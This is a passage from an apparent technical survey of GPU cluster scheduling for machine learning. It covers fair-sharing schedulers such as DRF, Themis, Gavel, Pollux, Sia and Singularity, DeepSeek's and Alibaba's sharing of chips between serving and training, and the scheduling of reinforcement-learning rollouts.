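Most of these systems serve one large training job that engineers look after. A group running eight-GPU experiments from an ordinary Slurm script still has to write its own code to save and resume them. If it doesn't, a preemption five hours into a six-hour experiment wastes 40 GPU-hours. That is negligible for a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, but the researcher has to wait in the queue again and rerun the experiment from the start.

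An interrupted job can spend longer waiting to restart than it spent on the work it lost. In *OAK*, Alibab (2026) argues that schedulers designed to maximise the work done at each moment keep passing over jobs that have waited a long time, and give too little weight to restart overhead. The OAK scheduler accounts for both waiting time and restart overhead. In simulations with frequent failures, it reduced average completion times by 34 to 58 per cent and the longest completion times by 58 to 76 per cent, compared with the scheduler it builds on. These simulations covered only 12 GPUs, and a physical test used four, so the effect on a cluster like Meta's is unknown.

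Small jobs often start sooner. On the university cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, the median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs. About a third of all jobs on that cluster ran until their time limit. Some were meant to, but the rest lost their unsaved work even though they weren't preempted. The code that lets preempted jobs save and resume would have helped them too.

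Kokolis and colleagues do not report which research groups owned the displaced jobs, so whether safety research or any other field lost more than its share cannot be determined from their figures. A group on Meta's clusters could partly protect itself by splitting its work into jobs shorter than two hours. Slurm would never preempt these jobs, but each would have to wait in the queue.

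## Themis, Gavel, Pollux and Singularity: fair shares and jobs that change size

Slurm's fair-share factor moves a group up the queue when it has used less than its promised share of the cluster. It counts an hour on any GPU the same, although an hour on scattered or outdated chips may produce much less work. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers described several schedulers that measure something closer to the work produced. Themis compares how long users wait for finished work, Gavel compares how fast jobs run on different chips, and Pollux tries to maximize training progress across a cluster. Microsoft's Singularity moves and resizes jobs to get the most work out of a whole fleet. Pollux and Singularity both rely on elastic training, which can continue when the number of accelerators assigned to a job changes.

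### Max-min fairness and dominant resource fairness

Most fair-sharing rules start from max-min fairness, which makes the smallest share as large as possible. If three teams each want as much of a 96-GPU cluster as they can get, each gets 32 GPUs. If one wants only 16, it gets 16 and the other two get 40 each. Administrators can also give teams weights. Two teams with weights of 1 and 2, for example, would get 32 and 64 GPUs.

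Jobs also need CPU cores and memory, so Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) extended the rule to several resources in *Dominant Resource Fairness*. Their method, DRF, finds each user's dominant resource, which is the one where the user holds the largest fraction of the cluster's total, and applies max-min fairness to those fractions.

For example, a cluster might have 12 nodes with eight GPUs and 64 CPU cores each, for a total of 96 GPUs and 768 cores. One team runs coding evaluations, which need many cores to check model-written programs. Another trains small models. DRF gives each team two-thirds of its dominant resource.

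| | Evaluation team | Training team |
|---|---|---|
| Needs of one task | 1 GPU, 16 cores | 1 GPU, 4 cores |
| Tasks running | 32 | 64 |
| Share of the GPUs | 33% | 67% |
| Share of the cores | 67% | 33% |

An equal split of 48 GPUs each would not work here. The evaluation team's 48 tasks would take all 768 cores, so the training team could not run anything.

A simpler rule would add up each user's shares of all resources and equalise the totals. Ghodsi and colleagues give an example where this leaves one of two users with 43 per cent of both the CPUs and the memory, so that user would be better off alone on half of the cluster. DRF prevents this by guaranteeing each of *n* users at least 1/*n* of some resource, if they want that much.

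### Why equal GPU counts can be unfair

DRF hands out resources as running tasks finish, which works well when tasks are short. But *Themis* (Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the median training task on a large internet company's cluster took 3.75 GPU-hours. A team that arrives just after everyone else's tasks have started may therefore wait hours for a GPU, even though the scheduler is following DRF. Tiresias, an earlier scheduler, avoids this by leasing GPUs for a limited time and then giving them to the job that has used the least GPU time so far.

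Leases don't help with placement. Suppose two jobs need four GPUs each, and the cluster has two four-GPU nodes. A scheduler that only counts GPUs may give each job two GPUs on each node. The shares are equal, but both jobs may run more slowly than if each had its own node. The slowdown varies between models. VGG16, an image-recognition model with very many parameters, slows down a lot when its GPUs are on different nodes, while ResNet-50 hardly does.

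Chips of different ages cause a similar problem. *Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads* (Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50 trained nearly ten times as fast on NVIDIA's V100 as on its older K80, while A3C, a small reinforcement learning model, trained only twice as fast. If each user gets one chip, a user with a K80 has an equal share of the GPUs but may get about a tenth of the speed of a user with a V100.

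### Themis: finish-time fairness and an auction

Themis measures fairness by when work finishes. For each user's work,

*ρ* = completion time on the shared cluster ÷ completion time on a private equal share

With four users, each user's private share is a quarter of the cluster. Work that would take ten hours on that quarter but takes twelve on the shared cluster, including time in the queue, has a *ρ* of 1.2. If *ρ* is 1 or less, the user has no reason to want a separate cluster. Operators had told Mahajan and colleagues that long waits led some groups to buy their own hardware.

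Waiting raises *ρ* much more for short jobs than for long ones. An hour in the queue adds 1 to the *ρ* of a one-hour job but only 0.02 to that of a 50-hour job, so Themis tends to run short jobs first. A ten-minute evaluation that waits half an hour, as in the example based on Acme, would have a *ρ* of 4.

Themis treats all the jobs that a user runs in search of one good model as a single "app". It assigns GPUs by auction:

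1. Each GPU has a lease, which lasted ten minutes in the main tests. When leases expire, a central program asks every app for its current *ρ*.
2. The program offers the free GPUs to the apps with the highest values. In the main tests, these were the worst-off 20 per cent.
3. Each of these apps bids by listing the *ρ* it expects with each possible set of GPUs, taking placement into account.
4. The program finds the division of GPUs that gives the highest product of 1/*ρ* across the bidders.
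5. Each winner gives up part of its GPUs, depending on how much its presence hurts the other bidders. These GPUs go at random to apps outside the auction.

Mahajan and colleagues give the example of an app on a 16-GPU cluster that four apps share. The app needs about 10,000 GPU-seconds, so it would take 2,500 seconds on its private share of four GPUs. With two GPUs it would take 5,000 seconds, so it bids a *ρ* of 2. With four GPUs it bids 1, and with eight it bids 0.5.

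If two identical apps like this compete for eight GPUs, the product is highest when each gets four. Without the first app, the second would have had all eight GPUs and a *ρ* of 0.5 instead of 1. Because the first app halves the second's result, it keeps only half of its four GPUs. The same applies to the second app, so each ends up with two GPUs, and the remaining four go to apps that were already closer to a fair result. This reduction keeps apps from gaining by lying, but in this case the worst-off apps lose half the GPUs they won.

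### Gavel: equal progress on unequal chips

Gavel, the scheduler that Narayanan and colleagues built, replaces GPU counts with effective throughput, which is a job's average speed across the chips it uses:

effective throughput = Σ (speed on each chip type × fraction of time on that type)

A job that completes 4 training steps per second on one chip and 1 on another, and divides its time equally between them, has an effective throughput of 2.5 steps per second. For fair sharing, Gavel divides each job's effective throughput by the throughput the job would get from an equal amount of time on every chip. It then makes the smallest of these ratios as large as possible.

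The next table applies this to two users, each with many single-GPU jobs, who share one V100 and one K80. User A's jobs run at speed 10 on the V100 and 1 on the K80, similar to ResNet-50. User B's jobs run at 2 and 1, similar to A3C.

| Division | User A's chips | User B's chips | A's speed | B's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time on both | Half of each | Half of each | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| One chip each | V100 | K80 | 10 | 1 |
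| Gavel's rule | 63% of the V100 | 37% of the V100, all of the K80 | 6.35 | 1.73 |

To find the last row, let *x* be A's fraction of the V100. The K80 goes to B, who loses less by using it. A's speed is then 10*x*, and B's is 2(1 − *x*) + 1, or 3 − 2*x*. The smaller ratio is highest when the two are equal:

10*x* ÷ 5.5 = (3 − 2*x*) ÷ 1.5

This gives *x* ≈ 0.63. Both users are about 15 per cent faster than with equal time on both chips, even though B uses more than twice as much GPU time as A. The gain depends on B having several jobs, so that B can use both chips at once. If each user had only one single-GPU job, Gavel could do no better than equal time.

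Gavel turns these fractions into a schedule in rounds of about six minutes. In each round, it gives priority to jobs that have had less than their target time on a chip type. The user adds about ten lines of code so that a job can save its state at the end of a round and resume later.

The same method can serve other goals, such as finishing a batch of jobs as early as possible or minimising the cost of rented chips. It can also combine rules. For instance, a research team and a product team could split a cluster according to assigned weights, with the research team running its jobs in order of arrival and the product team dividing its share equally among its jobs.

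### Pollux: changing GPU counts and batch sizes together

With Themis and Gavel, the user still decides how to train the model. Pollux, which Qiao, Choe and colleagues (2020) describe in *Pollux*, also changes the batch size, the number of training examples that a model processes before each update. A large batch keeps more GPUs busy, because they spend less of their time exchanging results. But each example usually contributes less to learning, so a job can process data faster without learning faster. Pollux therefore defines goodput for a training job as

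goodput = throughput × statistical efficiency

Throughput is the number of examples per second. Statistical efficiency is the progress per example, compared with the batch size the user started with. If *M*₀ is the starting batch size and *M* the new one, then

efficiency = (*φ* + *M*₀) ÷ (*φ* + *M*)

Here *φ* is the gradient noise scale, which measures how much the gradient varies between training examples. When it varies widely, averaging over more examples is useful, so a large batch loses little efficiency. The noise scale often rises during training, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

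Suppose a job started with batches of 200 images and now runs on eight GPUs. Each GPU needs 4 milliseconds per image, and exchanging results takes 0.2 seconds per update. In the table, *φ* is 1,000 early in training and 10,000 later.

| Batch size | Images per second | Early efficiency | Early goodput | Late efficiency | Late goodput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 667 | 100% | 667 | 100% | 667 |
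| 800 | 1,333 | 67% | 889 | 94% | 1,259 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 46% | 738 | 88% | 1,407 |

Of these three sizes, 800 is best early in training and 1,600 is best later. The right number of GPUs changes too. If exchanging results takes 0.1 seconds on two GPUs, their best goodput is about 400 early and 440 late. Going from two GPUs to eight therefore adds about twice as much goodput late in training as it does early on.

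A small program inside each job measures the job's speed and *φ*, chooses the batch size, and adjusts the learning rate (the size of each update) to match. Every 60 seconds, a central scheduler uses these measurements to recalculate how many GPUs each job should have. A job starts on one GPU and can get at most twice the largest number it has had so far, so Pollux measures how well the job scales before giving it many GPUs.

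The central scheduler calculates each job's speedup, which is its goodput divided by the goodput it would get with an equal share of the cluster. Administrators choose how to average the speedups. An ordinary average favours jobs that make good use of many GPUs. Other settings give more weight to the slowest jobs but somewhat reduce overall progress. Pollux also lowers the score of any plan that moves a job, because each restart took 15 to 120 seconds.

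### Sia: elastic jobs on mixed chips

Pollux treats all GPUs as alike, and Gavel gives each job a fixed number of them. *Sia* (Jayaram Subramanya, Arfeen and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches to remove both limits. The scheduler first runs each job on one GPU of each type, for less than 20 GPU-seconds per type. It then estimates the job's goodput for different numbers of each GPU type, and corrects the estimates as the job runs.

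Sia allocates GPUs only in sets of one, two, four or eight within an eight-GPU node, or as several whole nodes. It therefore has far fewer options than Pollux, but it matched Pollux's performance on GPUs of a single type.

In an example from the study, a cluster has two GPUs of type A and four of type B. Each job's score for a set of GPUs is its goodput on that set relative to its worst option. The first job scores 4 with all four type-B GPUs, and the second scores 4 with both type-A GPUs. Sia chooses this pairing because no other gives a higher total. If the jobs swapped GPUs, they would score only 1 and 3.

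### Singularity: moving and resizing jobs without changing their code

Elastic training usually requires the user to write a program that can save and restore its progress and adapt to a different number of GPUs. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Microsoft avoids this requirement.

A training program normally controls its GPU directly, which makes it hard to move. Singularity puts a separate program, the device proxy, between them. The proxy passes on the training program's commands and keeps track of its GPU memory. To move a job, Singularity goes through four steps:

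1. The job's workers, the parallel copies of the training program, agree on a stopping point when no messages between them are in progress. For very large models, this is the end of a training step.
2. Singularity saves each worker's exact state, including its place in the code, the contents of its GPU memory and any local files it has changed. It stores identical GPU data only once.
3. On the new nodes, it restores the workers and starts new proxies, which put the data back at the same GPU memory addresses.
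4. The workers reconnect and continue from where they stopped.

When Singularity deliberately stops a job, the job loses no work, unlike one that Slurm preempts. If hardware fails, a job on Singularity still loses the work done since its last automatic save.

Singularity resizes a job by changing how many workers share each GPU. A job with eight workers on eight GPUs can shrink to four GPUs, with two workers taking turns on each. Each training step takes about twice as long, but the program still has eight workers and the same batch size.

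Taking turns on a GPU would normally be very slow, because one worker can fill almost all of its memory. Swapping 32 gigabytes out and back in takes two to four seconds, while a training step may take a few hundred milliseconds. Workers with full copies of the same model hold identical parameters after each update, so Singularity keeps one copy on the GPU and performs the update once for all the workers there. It regularly checks that the results are identical and turns this shortcut off if they are not. Sharing a GPU added 64 to 163 per cent to the training time for some models without the shortcut, and under 3 per cent for most models with it.

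Microsoft uses these abilities to offer several levels of service. In the paper's illustrative figures, a "premium" job gets at least 95 per cent of the speed it would have on its own dedicated GPUs, so a ten-hour job would take at most about 10.5 hours. A "standard" job gets at least 70 per cent, which would stretch the same job to at most about 14.3 hours. "Basic" jobs get whatever is left. Singularity measures speed against the number of GPUs the user requested, which doesn't shrink as more jobs arrive, unlike the private share in Themis. Microsoft can therefore keep its promises only if it limits how many premium and standard jobs it accepts.

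### The original tests

| System | GPUs in the main test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis (2019) | 64 | Gandiva, Tiresias, Optimus and SLAQ | The highest *ρ* was lower by a factor of 1.75 to 3.25 |
| Gavel (2020) | 48, of three types | A fair-sharing rule that ignores chip type | Average completion time of 3.6 hours instead of 5.0 |
| Pollux (2020) | 64 | Optimus and Tiresias | 0.76 hours instead of 1.5 and 1.2 |
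| Singularity (2022) | Up to 32 | The same training without Singularity | Slowdown under 3% for most models |
| Sia (2023) | 44 to 64, of three types | Leading earlier schedulers | Average completion time 30–93% shorter |

Mahajan and colleagues also simulated 256 GPUs, and Narayanan and colleagues simulated 108. In simulations, Gavel improved average completion time by a factor of up to 3.5 when every job used one GPU and up to 2.2 when some jobs used as many as eight. Sia's developers report that it can handle clusters of at least 2,000 GPUs. Independent reviewers reproduced Sia's results from the released code, according to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*.

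Pollux's test favoured its rivals in one respect, because the researchers had tuned each job's GPU count and batch size in advance, which few users would do. With settings closer to what users choose, Optimus and Tiresias took 2.7 and 2.8 hours. But 72 per cent of the jobs trained small image-recognition or recommendation models and needed at most one GPU-hour each. Pollux moved each job about once every seven minutes, which added 8 per cent to running times, and a large language model would lose more time with every move.

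Shukla and colleagues measured the overhead of Singularity's methods. Moving a job took between 28 and 141 seconds, and halving its number of GPUs took up to 228 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters. The paper does not report how much more work Microsoft's fleet completed with these methods.

Small tests are still common. Mamirov's 2025 simulation used 64 GPUs, and 80 per cent of its 1,000 jobs needed four GPUs or fewer.

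### What has changed with large language models

Most of the gains reported for Gavel, Pollux and Sia are averages over jobs. They matter a great deal to researchers waiting for evaluations, but they are a poor measure of how efficiently a cluster trains its main model. On Shanghai AI Laboratory's Kalos cluster, pretraining used 94 per cent of the GPU time, so a scheduler could have halved the completion time of all the other jobs while affecting only the remaining 6 per cent.

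Pollux's method also doesn't fit the largest jobs well. It starts each job on one GPU, which cannot hold a large language model, and its speed formula assumes that every GPU has a full copy of the model. Sia extends the approach to jobs that split a model across GPUs, but *Rubick* (2024) reports that Sia's released code supports only jobs with full copies, and that its developers tested split models only in a small simulation.

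Rubick, a later scheduler, can also change how a job splits its model when the number of GPUs changes. In a test on 64 GPUs, the average job took 2.6 times as long under Sia as under Rubick. That result depends partly on a limit in Sia's released code, which kept the number of GPUs fixed for jobs that had to split their model.

More recent research builds on these systems. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) keeps Sia's scheduling method but skips the trial runs when it finds records of similar past jobs. *DeepShare* (2026), on clusters that many users share, cites both Gavel and Sia, and *Toward Co-adapting Machine Learning Job Shape and Cluster Topology* (2025) cites Sia.

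Very large jobs still use elastic training, but mainly to handle failures. Meta's method for 100,000 GPUs lets a job continue briefly without one of its replicas, so the job can shrink only by thousands of GPUs at a time. ByteDance's system instead keeps the job at full size.

Singularity has a similar limit. Many developers save memory by dividing the training state among all of a job's GPUs, so no two workers hold the same part of it and the job cannot shrink. Shukla and colleagues suggest dividing it among only as many GPUs as necessary. If the state fits on eight GPUs, a 32-GPU job can hold four copies of it and shrink to as few as eight.

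### Use in production

Simple fair sharing has been used in production the longest. Ghodsi and colleagues list several data-centre schedulers that used max-min fairness, and Mahajan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that operators widely used Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) and similar methods on GPU clusters. Kube-Batch's *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* describes a version for Kubernetes.

Of the newer systems, Singularity has the clearest link to production. In a 2022 paper, Shukla and colleagues describe it as Microsoft's managed service for AI work, designed for hundreds of thousands of accelerators. They do not specify how much of the fleet it managed.

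Themis, Gavel and Pollux were research systems. Mahajan and colleagues used records of real jobs to test Themis, but ran the tests on rented machines. Narayanan and colleagues call Gavel a prototype. The developers of Pollux, and later those of Sia, released their systems as open-source software. None of the papers on these systems reports daily use at an AI lab.

The production schedulers in earlier sections, such as Slurm and Meta's MAST, mostly use simpler rules that rank jobs without forecasting when each will finish. Themis needs such forecasts, and on a lab's cluster they would often be wrong because researchers stop many jobs early.

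### Users who misreport their needs

People cheat schedulers in practice. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for instance 80 per cent of the time. Some users ran pointless loops to reach the target. At a cloud provider, users disguised one type of task as another when their quota for the first type was too low.

Themis's auction is meant to remove any benefit from misreporting. In one simulation, eight identical apps competed for the only eight-GPU machine in a 64-GPU cluster whose other machines had two GPUs each. One app overstated how much faster it would run on the big machine. Overstating by up to 34 per cent did not make it finish any sooner. Beyond that, its auction payment rose sharply and it lost many of its GPUs. Unintentional errors of up to 20 per cent in the apps' estimates did little harm, changing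 the highest *ρ* by about 11 per cent.

Gavel offers no such protection. Suppose user B in the two-chip example claims that the V100 makes B's jobs four times as fast instead of twice. Gavel's rule would then give B 41 per cent of the V100 instead of 37. B's real gain over equal time on both chips would rise from 15 to 22 per cent, while A's would fall from 15 to 6. Narayanan and colleagues cite a proof that, with interchangeable chips, no fair-sharing rule can have all three of these properties:

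- lying never pays;
- every user does at least as well as with an equal private share;
- no user could gain without another losing.

A scheduler can measure speeds instead of relying on teams to report them, and both Gavel and Pollux do this while jobs run. B would then have to slow its jobs down on the K80 to support the lie, so it would get less work done. Measurement can't show whether a team needs the results of its jobs. Some companies leave that judgment to managers or to internal markets for chips.

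### Resizing and training results

Changing a job's size can change the model it produces if the batch size changes too. Large batches sometimes make a model perform worse on new data, and researchers did not fully understand why when Pollux appeared. Qiao and colleagues trained six kinds of model, none of them a large language model in pretraining, with different batch sizes. The best results differed by no more than 1 per cent for five of them and by up to 4 per cent for the sixth, a speech-recognition model.

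Pollux users can limit or fix the batch size while still letting the scheduler change the number of GPUs. Sia offers the same options, plus one that fixes both the batch size and the number of GPUs. Singularity never changes the batch size or the number of workers, so resizing a job should leave its training results essentially unchanged, apart from possible rounding differences from adding numbers in a different order.

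A fixed batch size matters most in research that compares training runs. A team might train two models on different data to test whether the change in data makes a model more honest. If the scheduler also gives the two runs different batch sizes, either change could explain a difference in honesty. Fixing the batch size rules out that second explanation, though the team may wait longer for its results.

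### Fairness among jobs, teams and purposes

Pollux and Kube-Batch's version of DRF calculate fair shares per job, and Themis calculates them per app, so a team with more jobs or apps gets more of the cluster. For example, if two teams share 100 GPUs, one with nine jobs and the other with one, and every job can use any number of GPUs, equal shares per job give the first team 90 GPUs and the second team 10. In Themis, a user could also get a second share by registering one project as two apps, and the auction would not detect it.

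Gavel can avoid this by dividing the cluster among teams first, then among each team's jobs. With equal weights, the two teams would get 50 GPUs each, however many jobs they submit. If the second team's job can use only 20 GPUs, the other 30 go to the first team. The developers also tried dividing the GPUs permanently by weight, which was simpler and also fair, but the cluster got about 17 per cent less work done.

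Every team can get a fair result and still have too little computing. If the number of apps on a Themis cluster doubles, each app's private share halves. An app can then take twice as long as before and still have a *ρ* of 1. To check whether a team got the share its leaders promised, a lab would have to compare the team's results with that share instead of an equal one.

None of these systems takes a job's purpose into account. A team that works on both safety and product features has one weight, and the scheduler does not distinguish between the two kinds of work when it allocates GPUs. A lab could give safety work its own account and weight, but managers would still have to set that weight and decide which jobs belong in the account.

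## DeepSeek and Alibaba: sharing chips among serving, training and reinforcement learning

Most of the schedulers described so far divide chips among jobs that can wait, but users of a served model notice a delay of a few seconds. Demand for serving also changes from minute to minute, while a large training run needs a fixed block of chips for weeks. Many companies therefore run a separate serving cluster sized for peak demand, and much of it is idle the rest of the time.

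Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, measured how uneven demand is. In a day of Microsoft's request records, the busiest minute had 1.7 times as many requests as the average minute. Within one five-minute stretch, the busiest second had 4.2 times as many as the average second. They also replayed a day of production requests on eight H800 GPUs, which on average used 19 per cent of their computing power and 14 per cent of their memory.

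A company could lend idle serving GPUs to training, but getting them back takes time. In the researchers' tests, loading a model and starting its software took between 32 and 58 seconds, depending on the model's size. A surge in requests may be over by then. Lending whole GPUs works better when demand falls for hours at a predictable time, as it does at night.

### DeepSeek's day and night reallocation

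The Chinese company DeepSeek published an account of how it serves its V3 and R1 models in February 2025. According to DeepSeek's *Day 6*, the company uses all its nodes for serving at the busiest times of day, then moves some of them to research and training at night. Over 24 hours from noon on 27 February, serving used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average, with eight H800 GPUs in each. If all 278 nodes were available throughout, the time left over for other work was

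(278 − 226.75) × 8 GPUs × 24 hours = 9,840 GPU-hours

The freed time is 18 per cent of the GPU-hours that the 278 nodes provide in a day, equivalent to 410 GPUs running around the clock. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Primer* reports that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, so the freed time would add up to a run of that size in about nine months. The usable time is probably lower, since nodes lose some time whenever they change roles.

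DeepSeek's averages don't show how many nodes were free at once. If serving used all 278 nodes for 16 hours and a smaller, constant number for the other eight, that smaller number would be about 124, leaving 154 nodes, with about 1,230 GPUs, free for eight hours. A long training job could use them by saving a checkpoint every morning and resuming at night, and a ten-minute restart would take up only 2 per cent of the eight hours. Small experiments and evaluations would fit easily too, but a researcher who needed a result by the afternoon would need other chips.

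DeepSeek also charges less at night. This may persuade some customers to move their requests out of the busy hours, which would lower the daytime peak but leave fewer nodes free for research at night.

### Rarely used models on Alibaba's cloud

Alibaba Cloud has a different problem, because its Model Studio service offers many models and most of them get little use. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 779 models on about 30,000 GPUs. The least popular 94 per cent of the models received 1.35 per cent of the requests but took up 17.7 per cent of the GPUs, or about 5,300. Each of these GPUs handled fewer than 0.2 requests per second on average, while a GPU serving a popular model can handle several.

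Loading several models onto each GPU helps only a little, because an 80-gigabyte GPU has room for at most two models with 14 billion parameters. A GPU can also switch models between requests, but language models take a long time to answer. If each of *M* models receives *λ* requests per second at random times and each request takes *T* seconds, the expected number of models with a request in progress is

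*M* × (1 − e^(−*λT*))

On Alibaba's service, *λ* was about 0.037 requests per second per model, or one request every 27 seconds, and *T* was about 17 seconds. With 100 models, about 46 would be in use at any moment. If GPUs can switch models only between requests, the service would need about 46 GPUs to answer fewer than four requests per second in total.

### How Aegaeon switches models in the middle of an answer

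Xiang and colleagues' system, Aegaeon, can switch models partway through an answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Alibaba's normal target is one token every 0.1 seconds, but a GPU may need only 0.025 seconds to produce one. The GPU can therefore produce tokens early and work on another model's requests while the software releases the finished tokens at a steady pace.

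In an example from the study, three models share a GPU and each switch takes one second.

| Seconds | Work on the GPU |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Model A produces 120 tokens for each of its requests |
| 3–4 | Switch to model B |
| 4–7 | Model B produces 120 tokens for each of its requests |
| 7–8 | Switch to model C |
| 8–11 | Model C produces 120 tokens for each of its requests |
| 11–12 | Switch back to model A |

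If users receive one token every 0.1 seconds, 120 tokens last 12 seconds. Model A is running again by the time its users have received all 120, so they notice no pause.

Aegaeon uses separate GPUs to read prompts and produce the first token of each answer. These GPUs handle requests roughly in order of arrival but group up to eight requests for the same model to avoid extra switches between models.

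The method depends on switching quickly between models. Starting the usual software for a model with 13 billion parameters can take 26.9 seconds, much of it spent on steps other than loading the model. Aegaeon keeps the software running, stores models in the node's main memory, and often copies the next model to the GPU while the current one is running. In the tests, about half of the switches were almost instantaneous and the rest took less than a second.

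With 16 GPUs, Aegaeon served up to 70 models and met at least 90 per cent of its deadlines for individual tokens. The reported figure of seven models per GPU counts only the ten GPUs that generated the tokens after the first one in each answer. Counting all 16 gives 4.4 models per GPU.

### The production trial

Alibaba then tried Aegaeon on 47 models in Model Studio, where it cut the number of H20 GPUs needed from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82 per cent. Average GPU utilisation rose to 48 per cent, compared with 13 to 34 per cent on the GPUs examined before the change. Xiang and colleagues saw no missed service targets during 70 hours of monitoring. Alibaba Cloud (2025) states that Model Studio now uses Aegaeon's core technologies.

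The size of the reduction depends on how many spare GPUs Alibaba had given these models before. Twenty-eight of the models needed one GPU each and 19 needed four, so one copy of each would have taken 104 GPUs. The old arrangement had more than eleven times that number, and Aegaeon had about twice that number. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from letting models share the spare capacity that Alibaba keeps for surges and failures.

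A lab with a few very popular models would save less, since those models keep their GPUs busy. Aegaeon also has little time to switch between models when users expect very fast answers. With targets of two seconds for the first token and 0.02 seconds for each later one, it did no better than an older system that keeps two models on each GPU.

### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Reinforcement learning needs the same kind of computing as serving and training, in turn. Each step of the learning process has four parts:

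1. The model attempts a batch of tasks, usually several times each. With 128 tasks and eight attempts at each, a step has 1,024 rollouts.
2. Software scores the rollouts, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running a program. This usually needs only CPUs, although some developers use another model as the judge.
3. The training software updates the model's weights, another name for its parameters, to make high-scoring attempts more likely.
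4. The new weights go to the GPUs that generate rollouts, and the next step begins.

Rollouts take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues measured their share at 71 to 87 per cent in tests where models acted over several turns, and *APRIL* (2025) puts it at more than 90 per cent.

Rollouts and weight updates also suit different chips. The speed of generating text in a rollout depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read its memory, while the speed of a weight update depends on how fast it can calculate. NVIDIA's H20 has faster memory than the H800 and costs about a third as much to rent, so it is a cheap choice for rollouts. It has about 15 per cent of the H800's calculating speed, which makes it a poor choice for updates.

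### A timeline with uneven rollouts

Suppose a job has four GPUs for rollouts and four for training. The rollout GPUs finish their work after 2, 3, 4 and 10 minutes. Updating the weights takes 4 minutes, and sending them to the rollout GPUs takes 1 minute.

| Minutes | Rollout GPU 1 | Rollout GPU 2 | Rollout GPU 3 | Rollout GPU 4 | Four training GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Rollouts | Rollouts | Rollouts | Rollouts | Idle |
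| 2–3 | Idle | Rollouts | Rollouts | Rollouts | Idle |
| 3–4 | Idle | Idle | Rollouts | Rollouts | Idle |
| 4–10 | Idle | Idle | Idle | Rollouts | Idle |
| 10–14 | Idle | Idle | Idle | Idle | Update |
| 14–15 | Receive weights | Receive weights | Receive weights | Receive weights | Send weights |

The eight GPUs provide 120 GPU-minutes, but rollouts use only 19 and the update only 16. Even without the training GPUs, the uneven rollouts would waste 21 GPU-minutes while three GPUs wait for the fourth to finish. Adding GPUs may not shorten this wait if a single long answer causes it, because the model has to produce that answer one token at a time.

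The scheduler's records would show all eight GPUs as allocated for the full 15 minutes. *RL Post-Training*, by Lamba, Berce and colleagues, puts the idle time in typical reinforcement learning at 40 to 60 per cent.

A lab can arrange the work in several other ways. The times below apply to the same example.

| Arrangement | Time per step | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pools that take turns | 15 minutes | Each pool waits for the other |
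| All eight GPUs do both kinds of work | 12 minutes | The same chips have to suit both, and long rollouts still hold up the rest |
| Separate pools, with rollouts one step ahead of training | 11 minutes | The model learns from slightly outdated rollouts |
| Separate pools that never wait for each other | About 6 minutes | Some rollouts are several steps out of date |
| Separate pools shared by several jobs | 15 minutes or slightly more | Each job may run a little more slowly |
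| Extra rollouts on preemptible GPUs | Depends on how many are free | The extra GPUs can disappear at any time |

When all eight GPUs do both rollouts and updates, the longest rollout still takes 10 minutes, but the update takes only 2. When the pools never wait for each other, each rollout GPU starts a new task as soon as it finishes one. The four rollout GPUs then complete 19 GPU-minutes of rollouts in just under 5 minutes and need another minute to receive new weights.

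These arrangements can overlap. The system in *Bidirectional Resource Scheduling for Disaggregated and Asynchronous RL Post-Training* (2026) keeps separate pools but lets either one borrow GPUs from the other. *JigsawRL* (2026) proposes running parts of different jobs on the same GPU at the same time, such as one job's slow final rollouts and another's weight update. The software has to choose which parts to combine, because two weight updates at once may not fit in the GPU's memory.

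### RollMux and Weave: several jobs in the same two pools

In *RollMux* (2025), Wu, Cao and colleagues at Alibaba and two universities describe a scheduler that runs one job during another's idle time. They later published it under a new name in *Weave* (2026). On Alibaba's production clusters, monthly reinforcement learning jobs rose from 5,000 in April 2025 to more than 14,000 in September.

Weave puts jobs into small groups that share a pool of H20s for rollouts and a pool of H800s for training. While job A updates its weights, job B generates rollouts, and then they swap. Each job still trains only on rollouts from its current weights.

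Jobs that are badly matched can slow each other down. Two jobs that both spent most of their time on rollouts took 1.4 and 1.6 times as long when paired as they would have alone. Weave therefore estimates the time each job needs by assuming that every answer reaches its maximum length. It adds a job to a group only if, by that estimate, all the jobs in the group would still meet their targets.

Switching between jobs could also cancel out the gains, because loading a job's data from disk took up to 136 seconds. Weave keeps the data in each node's main memory, which cuts the switching time to 6 seconds or less but limits a node to two to five jobs. When only a few long rollouts remain, Weave moves them onto a small number of GPUs so that the next job can start on the others. Moving them increased throughput by 6 to 28 per cent.

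The main test replayed two weeks of Alibaba's records, with 200 jobs.

| Arrangement | Average cost per hour | H800s at peak | H20s at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pools for every job | $940 | 328 | 328 |
| All work on H800s | $710 | 328 | 0 |
| Weave | $510 | 152 | 216 |

Giving every job its own separate pools cost more than running everything on the expensive chips, because the idle time cost more than the cheaper chips saved. All jobs met their targets under Weave. However, each target was set at random between one and two times the job's running time alone, so some jobs could have slowed down considerably without missing theirs. In three smaller tests, sharing lengthened each step by only 2 to 10 per cent on average.

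Other developers have reached similar conclusions. A simulation in *PlexRL* (2026), based on three months of cluster records, found that sharing GPUs among jobs would let the same cluster do about 1.8 times as much reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the idle time mainly to reserving GPUs for individual jobs, not to a shortage of GPUs. Lamba and Kamal announced in *Minimize idle accelerators* (July 2026) that the open-source project llm-d could interleave jobs this way on Kubernetes.

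### RLBoost: rollouts on GPUs that may disappear

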